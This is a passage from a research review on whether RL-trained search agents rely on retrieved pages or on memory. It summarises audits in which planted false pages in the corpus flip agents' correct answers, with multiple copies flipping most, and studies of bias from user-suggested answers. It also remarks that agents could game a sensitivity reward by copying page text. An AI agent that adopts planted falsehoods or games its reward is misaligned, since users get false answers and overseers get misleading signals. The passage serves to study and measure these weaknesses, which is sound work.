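because a model can always ignore the extra tokens. The inequality shows that more context allows the weights to store less. It does not show that training will find such a solution, and in small synthetic tasks it did so only sometimes. Longer contexts made models more dependent on their examples for simple operations on bits and strings, but not for arithmetic modulo 10. Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that dependence grows when the context offers an easier solution than learning the rule.

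In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) introduced search during pretraining. They inserted queries and search results into ordinary web documents and trained models called QueryLM, with up to 3.3 billion parameters, to continue the text. They kept only results that shared enough words with the text that followed, and excluded those results from the loss. The models therefore learned from unusually clean search results, chosen for being helpful.

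To see how far evidence could move QueryLM, they took 1,000 facts from its training documents and edited the retrieved evidence to support a false value, such as 1889 for the year of Albert Einstein's birth instead of 1879. They measured

preference = log P(true value) − log P(false value)

and compared QueryLM with an ordinary model that had used the same amount of computation. After both had learned from conversations that included searches, the 3.3-billion-parameter versions scored as follows:

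| Model | No evidence | True evidence | False evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 0.38 | 0.46 | −0.57 |
| QueryLM | 0.30 | 0.78 | −0.93 |

Evidence moved QueryLM further in both directions, so it became more responsive to evidence but no better at telling true from false. A preference of 0.30 corresponds to odds of only about 1.35 to 1, so these models had barely learned the facts and the evidence had little prior knowledge to overcome. Search pretraining alone did not make QueryLM easier to mislead. Before the conversation training, false evidence moved the ordinary 3.3-billion-parameter model to −1.00 and QueryLM only to −0.75.

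### Why some data favour context and others memory

Most of these findings fit the idea that training strengthens the model's use of whichever source, the documents or its own memory, would remove more of its remaining errors. Training on documents that supply facts the model does not know strengthens its use of the documents. If the documents repeat facts it already knows and it already reads well, memory can help remove the errors that remain. Training on documents that are sometimes wrong strengthens its use of memory, provided that memory is wrong less often than the documents.

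The standard search-agent recipe should mostly fall under the first case. Qwen2.5-7B can answer only about 30% of Natural Questions from memory, so for most questions the page is what Goyal and colleagues would call context-critical. A stronger starting model could answer more of the questions from memory, so its training would contain more of the examples that reduced reliance on context. If two agents were trained on the same questions and documents, the one that started with more knowledge could therefore learn to rely on memory while the other learned to rely on the documents.

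### From predicting text to earning reward

All of this assumes that a reward for correct answers acts on a model in the same way as supervised training, and a short calculation suggests that it does so only in part. Treat each answer as simply right or wrong, and let *p* be the probability that it is right. In supervised training, one question pushes up the log-odds of a right answer with strength 1 − *p*. In GRPO, the corresponding strength is the expected standard deviation of the scores within a group of attempts. With five attempts, as in Search-R1, the values are:

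| Chance of a right answer | Supervised training | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Supervised training gives a question that the model almost always fails about 20 times the weight of one it almost always answers correctly, while GRPO gives it less than half the weight. Goyal and colleagues attribute the early surge toward context that they saw to examples with high loss, and an agent trained on rewards would learn much less from questions it nearly always got wrong. This may not matter much if the starting model already reads pages well enough to answer many of the questions correctly.

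The later drift toward memory could also occur under reinforcement learning. The earlier reward calculation assumed that an agent reads every page correctly and so learns nothing from questions where memory and page agree. Real agents misread pages. If a passage about a halftime show names both Coldplay and Beyoncé, an agent that remembers the right performer will succeed more often than one that relies on the passage alone. At a success rate of 95%, such questions still produce updates, slightly stronger than those in supervised training. But these updates favour memory only where memory prevents mistakes. Supervised training can also favour memory because the model sees the correct response as it learns and can often guess the rest from the first few words, which does not apply to reinforcement learning.

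The effect of contradictions should carry over less well to a search agent trained with reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues' model saw the correct detail after every altered one, so it learned from each contradiction regardless of what it would have answered. A search agent trained on rewards learns from a false page only if at least one of its attempts rejects the page's claim, and an agent that usually copies what it retrieves rarely makes such attempts. It would probably learn less than their model did from the same share of false pages, at least until it started to reject some of them.

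There is little evidence that directly compares the training stages. In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) tested models after supervised tuning, after preference tuning (which trains on pairs of better and worse responses) and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They mainly studied which contexts the models followed, using a score that is 0.5 when a feature of the text, such as its length, makes no difference to whether the model follows it. For one model, Llama 3.2 1B, they also tracked how often it followed its context overall. On two sets of counterfactual passages, that rate stayed at around 80% to 90% throughout supervised and preference tuning.

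Supervised tuning made the models favour passages that were fluent, short and similar in wording to the question. Preference tuning strengthened or weakened these biases depending on its data, and reinforcement learning mostly left their direction unchanged. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which followed an Olmo 3 model from pretraining to reinforcement learning, suggests that every stage affects how easily irrelevant text can change a model's answers.

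If search training also leaves earlier preferences in place, an agent will start out preferring well-written, relevant pages and may continue to do so. This doesn't hurt its accuracy when it searches a clean encyclopedia, where such pages are usually true. But a false page written to match the question would also be well written and relevant, so the same preference could lead the agent to trust it.

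## False pages planted in the corpus of open search agents

In the first half of *EchoSpec* (November 2026), Yang and colleagues tested directly whether trained agents accept false pages that match the question. They added such pages to the corpus and let seven released agents and several models they had trained themselves search as usual. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes agents more likely to adopt a repeated false claim. Their figures support this for some models but not for others, and don't show whether the agents were giving up answers they remembered.

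### How the audit works

The setup follows Search-R1, including its limit of four searches. The 1,114 questions come from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, another collection of multi-step questions. Each question has a known Wikipedia passage that states the answer.

One question is when the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. Flannery's article names William Randolph Hearst, and Hearst's article gives the year as 1887. A language model wrote short, differently worded pages claiming that Hearst entered publishing in 1890. Yang and colleagues added one, three or eight of these pages to the corpus and left the true articles in place. *DRNoise* (2026) uses a similar design with a single false document.

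In a parallel condition, the added pages had the same text except that they gave the true answer. A simple classifier based on word counts could barely tell true copies from false ones, scoring 0.60 to 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An agent therefore had to find the original source to know whether a copy was true or false.

The main measure is conditional deference. Yang and colleagues take the questions an agent answers correctly on the clean corpus and count how often it switches to the planted answer once the copies are added. Abstaining or giving another wrong answer does not count.

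### What the copies did

Of the questions it answered correctly with the clean corpus, Search-R1 switched its answer on 48% when one copy of a false page was planted and on 66% when eight were. The rate with eight copies is four to five points higher than for Qwen2.5-7B, the model it was trained from. Among models without Search-R1's training, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was no more resistant than the 7-billion one, switching on 63% with eight copies compared with 61%. Elsewhere, the paper gives Search-R1's rates as 46.0% and 69.1%, so differences of two or three points mean little.

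The copies also made Search-R1 stop searching earlier. It made 2.49 searches per question on the clean corpus and about 1.9 with eight copies, whether the copies were true or false. On the Flannery question, its first search returned three false copies, and it answered 1890 without looking up Hearst.

Training on a clean corpus rewards agents for stopping at the first stated answer, a habit that helps when the planted pages are true. Planting eight copies of a true page raised accuracy from 17–26%, depending on the agent, to 48–57%, while eight copies of a false page lowered it to 5–9%.

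### Finding the true source

Yang and colleagues then split the clean-correct questions by whether the agent had retrieved the passage that states the true answer. They did this for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B and for two versions they trained, one with an exact-match reward and one with a small penalty for wrong answers.

| Agent | False copies | Found the source | Switched if found | Switched if missed |
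|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 | 52.6% | 39.2% | 52.2% |
| Untrained | 8 | 20.1% | 30.8% | 69.7% |
| Exact-match reward | 1 | 72.0% | 27.0% | 56.8% |
| Exact-match reward | 8 | 31.2% | 33.7% | 81.9% |
| Penalty for wrong answers | 1 | 65.4% | 31.2% | 66.3% |
| Penalty for wrong answers | 8 | 22.1% | 24.5% | 84.5% |

With eight copies, the agents switched on 25% to 34% of questions when they found the source and on 70% to 85% when they missed it. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents weigh evidence well once they have it, and that the copies do harm by keeping them from finding the source.

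The split alone can't establish that, because the agents weren't randomly assigned to find the source or miss it. An agent that already doubts a claim is more likely to keep searching and less likely to adopt the claim. Some sources are also easier to find than others, perhaps because they concern better-known subjects.

Forcing an agent to search is a better test. Yang and colleagues compared the ordinary version of Search-R1 with one made to search at least three times per question. They hid passages that each version had already seen. With forced searching, the agent found the source on 29.5% of all questions, up from 14.0%. Deference fell from 40.3% to 20.2% with one copy of the false page, but only from 64.4% to 55.5% with eight.

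Extra searches can fail because the agent uses them to look up the planted answer. One question asks who wrote a song sung by the performer of "The Story". The right answer is Phil Hanseroth, but the planted copies named his twin brother, Tim. Search-R1's second query was "Tim Hanseroth". The results described him as a songwriter, which seemed to confirm the false claim. Yang and colleagues also report that forced agents still gave the answer from the eight copies after retrieving the source, which weakens their conclusion that agents weigh evidence well once they have it.

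Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, separated finding a source from using it by supplying the source themselves. They used questions that two agents, running on Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, had answered wrongly without documents, and in some runs they reminded the agents of those answers. When they placed the page with the right answer at the top of the search results, the agents often did not open it. When they put the decisive passage directly into the context, accuracy was 51.0 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points higher for Nemotron than with a neutral passage. These tests used only about 25 questions per agent and no planted falsehoods, but the same method would show how well an agent resists eight false copies when the source is certain to be in its context.

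### Seven released agents

The audit compares Search-R1 with six other agents trained by reinforcement learning. R1-Searcher and ReSearch use broadly similar training methods. ZeroSearch trains on documents that a language model writes in place of real search results. AutoRefine summarises its evidence before continuing and comes in two versions, one trained from a base model and one from an instruction-tuned model. AWA-RL has a reward meant to encourage abstention.

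| Agent | Switched, 1 copy | Switched, 8 copies | Found the source, 8 copies | Correct, 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 46.0% | 69.1% | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| ZeroSearch | 53.0% | 72.9% | 7.3% | 3.8% |
| AutoRefine (instruction-tuned) | 47.8% | 72.2% | 13.0% | 8.8% |
| AutoRefine (base) | 40.5% | 59.8% | 18.1% | 12.5% |
| ReSearch | 43.5% | 68.9% | 20.9% | 9.4% |
| R1-Searcher | 33.3% | 61.9% | 21.0% | 12.5% |
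| AWA-RL | 48.4% | 58.6% | 19.8% | 6.0% |

The last two columns cover all 1,114 questions, including those the agent got wrong on the clean corpus. With eight copies, every agent switched on more than half of the questions it had answered correctly on the clean corpus, so the weakness is not limited to Search-R1. ReSearch and R1-Searcher found the source equally often but differed by seven points in deference, so how often an agent switches does not depend only on how often it finds the source.

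AWA-RL had the lowest deference with eight copies but answered only 6.0% of questions correctly. It may have avoided some switches by not answering. In a related test without the true source, it reached its four-search limit and tried to search again in 59.6% of runs on one of the two test sets. When Yang and colleagues raised the limit to eight searches, its deference to eight copies rose to 67.2%.

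When the corpus held one copy of a false page, hiding passages an agent had already seen helped some agents, because a second search could no longer return that page. R1-Searcher's deference fell from 33.3% to 24.1% and ReSearch's from 43.5% to 32.0%. With eight copies, the change was at most about five points for any of the seven agents.

These agents differ in their starting models, training questions and prompts, so the ranking can't show how reinforcement learning changed any of them. Measuring that change requires testing the same model before and after training.

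### Whether training raised deference

Yang and colleagues trained three models with an exact-match reward on their own multi-step questions. The table compares each model with its untrained version and also includes Search-R1, which other researchers trained on different questions.

| Model | 1 copy, before and after | 3 copies, before and after | 8 copies, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.7%, 42.7% | 67.0%, 69.4% | 62.5%, 71.5% |
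| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9%, 35.2% | 57.2%, 59.5% | 58.8%, 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.3%, 33.8% | 67.5%, 61.3% | 70.0%, 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Search-R1 | 41.9%, 46.0% | 57.2%, 63.3% | 58.8%, 69.1% |

When the corpus held eight copies of a false page, reinforcement learning raised deference by about nine points in both of the Qwen models that Yang and colleagues trained. With one copy, it lowered deference by almost seven points in the larger Qwen model. In Llama, it lowered deference slightly at every number of copies. The claim that reinforcement learning amplifies deference therefore fits the Qwen models when there are many copies, but it doesn't hold in general.

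Even the Qwen increases are uncertain. Judging from clean-corpus accuracy, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's rate is based on about 200 questions and Search-R1's on about 295. With samples of that size, chance could shift the difference between two rates by roughly nine points in either direction. The gap of four to five points that Yang and colleagues emphasise is well within that margin, and the ten-point gap in the table is only just outside it. Two training runs of the 7-billion-parameter model gave different rates with eight copies, 63% and 69%.

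The untrained models' prompt also allowed them to abstain, while Search-R1's official prompt doesn't mention abstaining. Since an abstention never counts as a switch, this favours the untrained models. To check the effect, Yang and colleagues let Search-R1 abstain too. With already-seen passages hidden from both models, Search-R1 switched on 42.8% of questions with one copy and 66.0% with eight, compared with 41.0% and 60.1% for its untrained counterpart. The remaining gap is small enough to be chance.

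Using the same prompt doesn't fully solve the problem, because training also changes how often a model abstains when allowed to. In a test without the true source, the two Qwen models abstained on 36% and 49% of questions before exact-match training and on 5% or less afterward. Llama rarely abstained even before training. Deference to eight copies rose in both Qwen models but not in Llama. Three models are too few to settle the matter, but some of the increase could easily come from questions that the Qwen models declined before training and answered with the planted claim afterward.

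The results fit this explanation when split by whether the agent found the source. With eight copies, on questions where the agent missed the source and abstaining would have been sensible, exact-match training raised the rate of switching to the false claim from 70% to 82%. Training also made the agent better at finding the source, which lowered its overall switching rate. With eight copies, that rate was 67%, but it would have been about 72% if the trained agent had found the source only as often as the untrained one.

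### What a switch says about memory

Yang and colleagues did not test what the agents could answer without searching. When an agent switched answers, the switch therefore shows that the planted pages changed its answer, but not that it had remembered the right answer.

Suppose Search-R1 answers the Flannery question with 1887 when it has no search tool. Its switch to 1890 would then be over-deference, because it gave up a correct memory for a false page. If it instead answers 1895 without searching, it must have got 1887 from Hearst's article in the clean corpus and 1890 from the copies in the altered one. It would have copied what it read both times, with no correct memory to override. Conditional deference counts the two cases in the same way.

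This could even make training appear to raise deference when nothing about the agent's use of memory has changed. Suppose an agent switches on 40% of the questions it can answer from memory and on 80% of those it had to look up. Training teaches it to search better, so it now answers more questions correctly on the clean corpus:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-correct, known from memory | 100 | 100 |
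| Clean-correct, looked up | 100 | 200 |
| Switches among the known answers | 40 | 40 |
| Switches among the looked-up answers | 80 | 160 |
| Conditional deference | 60% | 67% |

The totals of 200 and 300 questions are close to the real ones for Qwen2.5-7B and Search-R1, and the increase in deference is close to the published one. The other numbers are invented, so they show only that this explanation is possible.

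The missing control is to ask each agent every question several times without the search tool, before adding any pages. Researchers could then report deference separately for questions the agent could answer correctly from memory and questions it had to look up, and compare the untrained and trained agents on questions that both could answer from memory. They would have to remove the tool completely, because Lin and colleagues found that Search-R1 searches on every question when it can. They would also have to repeat the control after training, because reinforcement learning can change how many questions an agent answers correctly from memory. *MMSearch-R1* (2025), which trained a model to search for information about images and text, found that the share of questions answered correctly without a search rose during reinforcement learning.

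Multi-step questions need one more check, because an agent can fail the full question without documents and still remember the fact that the false copies contradict. For example, it might remember that Hearst entered publishing in 1887 but not know that Flannery worked for him. Asking it directly when Hearst entered publishing would show whether it remembers the date.

The results would be most informative alongside a record of what the agent retrieved, which would distinguish cases where a false page conflicts only with the agent's memory from cases where the agent also retrieved the true source.

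Other studies use parts of this control. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tests a model only on questions it has answered correctly without the conflicting passage. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) asks for the model's own answer in free-form and multiple-choice versions before introducing a conflict. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) separates the questions a model can answer from the query alone.

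The nearest substitute in *EchoSpec* is a test that edits the source itself to give the false answer. Search-R1 gave the original answer on 24.1% and 28.5% of the two question sets with the clean corpus, and the edited answer on 15.0% and 19.3% after the edit. Memory might explain why it gave the edited answer less often, but the agent may also have missed the edited passage or found the original answer on another page.

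### When every document is false

In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) asked agents to answer questions without searching. They also replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one new document for each query. In one condition, every document was relevant but contained severe factual errors. They used 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 harder ones from BrowseComp-Plus, which the agents could almost never answer from memory.

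Without search, Search-R1 answered 32% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. When every document was false, it answered 10.5% of the HotpotQA and BrowseComp-Plus questions combined correctly. Since hardly any agent got a BrowseComp-Plus question right in that condition, this implies about 21% on HotpotQA. By the same calculation, HotpotQA accuracy fell from 33% to about 23% for ASearcher, another open 7-billion-parameter agent, and from 25% to about 13% for AutoRefine.

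Search-R1 kept about two-thirds of the accuracy it had from memory, even though everything it read was wrong. In *EchoSpec*, out of the questions it had answered correctly with a clean corpus, it kept its answer on at most a third when facing eight false copies. This may be because it had never known many of the answers it gave up.

The two tests differ in other ways that could also explain the gap. The false documents in *DeepStress* were often absurd, such as one that described Debussy as a 17th-century Baroque composer, and models resist implausible errors more than plausible ones. The documents also did not all give the same false answer. Some of the correct answers may have been guesses, because HotpotQA includes questions that compare two named things. Without search, Search-R1 answered 72.7% of those correctly, but only 20.5% of the questions that required finding one fact to reach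 the next.

The *EchoSpec* questions are of the second kind. If Search-R1 knew 20.5% of them, memory could account for anywhere from 0% to 78% of its correct answers on the clean corpus. That range is too wide to determine how much of its deference was over-deference.

Rousseau and colleagues also tested untrained Qwen2.5 models, which allows a rough comparison before and after training. They averaged accuracy with bad documents over three tests, in which the documents were false, irrelevant or from sources that looked unreliable. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 63% with good documents to 29% with bad ones, and Search-R1 fell from 80% to 35%, so both kept a little under half of their accuracy. SpiqaDR, which the same researchers trained from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to search scientific papers, fell from 61% to 24%, while its starting model fell from 60% to 22%. On this measure, training had little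 effect on the share of their accuracy that the agents lost, although the average does not isolate the effect of false pages.

Search-R1 also appeared to ignore signs that a source was unreliable. It answered 80.2% of questions correctly with true documents from reputable-looking sites, and 79.0% with equally true documents that read like clickbait and came from sites known for misleading content. Ignoring these signs did no harm in that test because the documents were true, but it would if the content were false.

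### Other comparisons before and after training

No other audit seems to plant false pages for the same open search agent before and after reinforcement learning and also record what the agent knew beforehand. Two other comparisons each use part of that design.

*KARL* (2026) trained GLM 4.5 Air, a large open model, to search document collections. After training, the agent's accuracy improved whether it had retrieved all, some or none of the documents needed for the answer. This suggests that reinforcement learning can improve how an agent uses evidence as well as how it searches, but the collections contained no planted falsehoods.

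In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) had much better control over what their models had learned, though the models were small and had no search engine. They trained the models from scratch on text games in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest. The key sometimes fails by chance, and occasionally it fails because the rule has changed and only a hammer works. After each failure, the player has to decide whether to keep trusting the learned rule.

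For a rule that changes in 5% of games, the probability that it has changed is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer at close to these rates, 22% and 56%. Afterwards they chose it 10% and 77% of the time. Training had made them more likely to choose whichever option was more probably correct, rather than favouring the learned rule or the new evidence in both cases.

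However, when the original training text showed the player switching at the right time in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 training runs learned the switch, and reinforcement learning made it rarer. The researchers could predict which runs would succeed by counting the groups of attempts in which at least one attempt switched and won. A run with about 35 such groups had an even chance of learning the switch. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before.

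For a search agent on a clean corpus, rejecting a page is the rare but correct action. If the agent kept rejecting pages at its initial rate, the invented example used earlier to calculate rewards would include about 1,000 groups in which this action is rewarded. That is far above the threshold of 35, but the threshold changed with the learning rate and model size, so it may not apply to a search agent. The players could also count how often the key had failed, while a search agent that reads one convincing false page has no repeated failures to count.

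## Reasoning traces and masked evidence

The planted pages in those audits often led agents to change their answers. Studies of what agents write while they search describe a seemingly opposite habit of settling on an answer from memory and searching mainly to confirm it.

### Searching to confirm an answer

*PaperSearchQA* (2026) used the Search-R1 recipe to train agents to answer questions from a collection of 16 million biomedical abstracts. Its researchers then read traces (the full text of runs) from several stages of training. The models could answer between 15% and 30% of the questions without searching. When an agent could already answer a question, it tended to write the answer, write that it would verify it, and then search. For example, when asked which brain region contains the nuclei that release certain hormones acting on the heart, the agent wrote that the hypothalamus plays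 a key role, searched to check this, and answered "hypothalamus".

A run like this cannot show how the agent would have handled a document that contradicted its guess. The researchers also found that agents usually answered as soon as the documents arrived, with little written reasoning about them. As training went on, agents more often just extracted keywords from the question and searched for them, so written guesses may have become rarer, though the researchers gave no counts. An agent can also have a guess that it doesn't write down.

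Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, tried to count such cases. They call a run prior-driven if the agent reaches its conclusion mainly from its own knowledge, and the retrieved text only confirms that conclusion or has little influence. They call a run evidence-driven if the retrieved text substantially influences the reasoning and the conclusion. GPT-5.5 labeled each run based on the question, the retrieved evidence, the agent's trace and the final answer.

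The boundary between the labels is unclear. The criteria count a run as evidence-driven if the agent uses a page to "verify" its answer, but as prior-driven if the page only "confirms" it. The hypothalamus run could fit either description. Guo, Chen and colleagues manually checked the supporting passages another model had selected, but they don't report comparing the judge's labels with human ones.

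They applied the labels to agents trained with their own method, CIPO, and with an earlier one called IGPO. During training, the prior-driven rate rose under IGPO and fell under CIPO, both on all validation questions and on those the agents answered correctly. The final agents differed as follows on seven test sets:

| Evidence-driven runs | IGPO | CIPO |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 29.9% | 41.9% |
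| Correctly answered questions | 59.4% | 70.2% |

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many wrong answers came from evidence-driven runs. The paper scores answers by word-level F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. The 7-billion-parameter agents averaged 0.457 with IGPO and 0.504 with CIPO. If those averages approximate the share of correct answers, only about 5% of IGPO's wrong answers and 13% of CIPO's came from evidence-driven runs. On the same assumption, between two and three points of CIPO's 12-point advantage come from answering more questions correctly.

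Most of the wrong answers are probably not prior overrides, which require a page that gives the right answer. The judge had no third label for runs where the search found nothing useful. In those runs, the agent can only guess from memory or abstain, and the judge would probably label a guess as prior-driven.

A prior-driven run is not necessarily a failure, since about 41% of IGPO's correct answers came from such runs. By Lin, Chen and colleagues' figures, Search-R1 could have already known up to 70% of the answers it got right. When the page agrees with what the agent remembers, relying on memory does no harm on that question.

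The rise under IGPO is also weak evidence about the standard recipe, because IGPO rewards each turn as well as the final answer. *A²TGPO* (2026) explains that IGPO rewards a turn for raising the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer. A turn includes the agent's own reasoning, so an agent might earn some of this reward by writing down a correct guess before retrieving any page. To find out what the standard recipe does, researchers would need the same labels for an agent rewarded only for its final answers and for the model it started from.

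Even then, a change in the labels could reflect a change in writing style. Training may make agents write less about the pages they read, as the traces in *PaperSearchQA* suggest, and the judge would then have fewer signs that a page mattered.

### Scoring a step with the page hidden

During training, CIPO measures a page's influence from the agent's own probabilities and does not use the judge. It calculates how likely the agent's next step would have been if the agent had been unable to read the page.

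Suppose the agent has a history *h*, which runs from the question to its latest query, and receives a block of retrieved text *E*. It then writes a next step *a*, made up of *m* tokens of reasoning and a new query. The training software adds up the log-probabilities of those tokens with *E* visible. It then scores the same tokens again while preventing them from attending to *E* in every layer of the model. The block stays in place, so the length of the text and the position of each token don't change. The difference, divided by the number of tokens, is the evidence-access log-likelihood ratio:

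EALR = [log P(*a* | *h*, *E* visible) − log P(*a* | *h*, *E* hidden)] / *m*

A positive value means the retrieved text made the step more likely, and a negative value means it made the step less likely. A value near zero means the agent would probably have written the same thing without the text.

In an invented example that reuses the fragrance question, a first search has returned a passage naming Britney Spears. The next step is a query of four tokens, the first of which identifies the singer. The example assumes that hiding the passage changes only that token's probability.

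| Next query | Probability of the name, passage visible | Probability of the name, passage hidden | EALR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spears, learned from the passage | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Spears, already remembered | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Beyoncé, despite the passage | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.35 |

In the first row, log(0.80/0.05) is 2.77, and dividing by four gives 0.69. The agent in the second row writes the same correct query but gets almost no credit because it already knew the singer. The measure captures how much a page influenced the agent, whether or not the page was true. If the passage had falsely named a third singer and the agent had believed it with the same probabilities as in the first row, the score would still have been 0.69.

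EALR is closely related to the persuasion score that Du and colleagues proposed. Averaged over all the steps an agent might take, and without the division by *m*, EALR has the same formula as that score, but applied to the next step instead of the answer. *InfoPO* (2026) had earlier used a similar comparison, with and without the feedback an agent had just received, to reward agents that work with users.

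The calculation hides only the latest block, so a second page that repeats what an earlier one established will score close to zero even if the agent reads it carefully. An agent could probably raise its score by copying sentences from a page into its reasoning, because the copied words are much more likely when the page is visible. Copying might also persuade a judge that the run was evidence-driven, without changing the answer. The scored step includes reasoning and any new query but not the final answer, so the reward never directly measures whether a page changed the agent's conclusion.

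### What happens when training rewards sensitivity

CIPO combines this score with the usual reward for a correct answer. The agent attempts each question 16 times, and CIPO standardises the two rewards separately across the 16 attempts. Each turn then receives credit for its own EALR, the EALR of later turns, and the final answer.

Even if all 16 attempts are correct, EALR can favour the ones in which the retrieved text had more influence, which gives the agent feedback that ordinary GRPO cannot. In the invented training set used earlier, this would apply to many of the 400 questions where memory and page agree. The extra feedback would push the agent toward the page on those questions, although they contain no evidence about whether it should believe a page that contradicts its memory.

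Guo, Chen and colleagues tested each part of the reward separately. Using the annotations of which passages supported the reference answer, they counted the runs that relied on supporting text, and those that relied on text that was irrelevant or contradicted the reasoning needed. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Reward | Used supporting evidence | Used irrelevant evidence | Average F1 |
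|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 21.9% | 11.3% | 0.372 |
| EALR only | 48.5% | 28.9% | 0.430 |
| Both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 0.504 |

Rewarding sensitivity alone more than doubled the agent's use of both supporting and irrelevant evidence, so it became more responsive but not more selective. With both rewards, the agent used supporting evidence even more often, and it used irrelevant evidence less often than the agent rewarded only for correct answers. The 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

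The 21.9% in the first row is the paper's closest measurement of the standard recipe, and it suggests that an agent rewarded only for correct answers often makes little use of supporting text. But the comparison is uncertain, because the F1 scores in that row match those of the Search-R1 model in the paper's main results on every test set. Ordinary GRPO averaged 0.429 in a separate comparison using the same starting model. The combined reward improved F1 by 0.075 over that average, compared with 0.132 in the table.

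A further experiment on the smaller model kept the reward for correct answers but varied which text counted toward the sensitivity reward. When only passages that did not support the answer counted, the agent used irrelevant evidence in 45.3% of runs and its average F1 was 0.345, compared with 10.6% and 0.456 under ordinary CIPO. An agent can therefore learn to depend on unhelpful text even when it is rewarded for correct answers.

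None of these experiments planted a false page. On a clean corpus, the reward for correct answers trains the agent to avoid passages that mislead it, most of which are irrelevant. The false pages in *EchoSpec* were highly relevant and gave a direct answer, so an agent trained to select relevant passages might accept them more readily. The 9.1% figure does not measure over-deference either, because it combines irrelevant and contradictory text and does not account for what the agent remembered.

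### How a suggested answer steers the search

An agent that starts with a hypothesis can err by looking for evidence that favours it or by giving too little weight to good evidence against it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) argues that most work on confirmation bias in language models has examined how models judge evidence they are given, even though agents also choose what to examine.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured both. They built small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents, so that agents had no relevant facts to remember. In one world, agents were asked who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. The correct answer was Dagny Vantiel, and a matching set of documents supported a wrong candidate, Maren Corvane. Agents could search by keyword and open documents, using up to eight tool calls.

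In half of the runs, the user's message included a wrong suggestion: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" Xiao and Yu ran each model on about 200 worlds, both with and without the suggestion. They recorded whether any document supporting the right answer appeared in the search results, whether the agent opened one, and what it answered. The table shows the six models that became clearly less accurate with the suggestion. The first three columns give the drop in percentage points caused by the suggestion, and the last gives the share of runs in which the agent gave the suggested answer despite having opened a document that contradicted it.

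| Model | Accuracy | Found counter-evidence | Opened counter-evidence | Followed suggestion after opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% |

The two GPT models lost accuracy mostly because their searches no longer returned the documents they needed. In the 66 runs where Sol did open one, it never followed the suggestion. Qwen3-Next usually still found the documents but opened them less often. The last three models had little trouble finding counter-evidence and often kept the wrong answer after opening it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

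Part of the GPT models' result may come from the search tool. Luna's queries repeated the suggested name more often, and a keyword search for "Maren Corvane" returns documents about Maren Corvane. A person checking the suggestion in good faith might type the same query. The experiment cannot separate this effect of the wording from a preference for supporting evidence, although either one can keep the model from finding the right document.

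The suggestions also came from a user, so an agent may have followed them out of trust in the user. When Xiao and Yu asked agents to state their own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent. This result is limited evidence about memory, because the agents had no memory of the fictional world they were asked about and their hypotheses were close to blind guesses. A confidently remembered answer might influence a search more strongly.

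Telling models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis made some of them more accurate, though not always by making them open more of it. The share of runs in which Qwen3-Next opened counter-evidence rose by 22.5 percentage points, and its accuracy rose by 23.0 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points with almost no change in what it opened. MiniMax's share of runs with opened counter-evidence rose by 7.0 points, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

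Earlier searches can also influence an agent. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu started some runs with a record of ten search steps that led nowhere. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in 100% of runs with no record, 87% of runs with an unrelated record of about the same length, and 23.5% of runs with the dead-end record. Seven other models also switched less often with the dead-end record than with the unrelated one, by 4 to 17 percentage points.

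In a third experiment, moving the document for a wrong candidate ahead of the one for the right candidate made nine of the ten models adopt the wrong answer more often, by 8 to 66 points. When agents received all the evidence in full without having to search, order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten. Agents that must search may settle on an early page that they would have weighed against others if they had seen them all together, but the two set-ups also differed in other ways, including the effort of opening documents.

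### Why both kinds of study could be right

In the trace studies, agents seem to rely on memory, while in the audits they readily accept false pages. The same tendency may produce both results, because hiding a page is a different test from contradicting the agent's memory.

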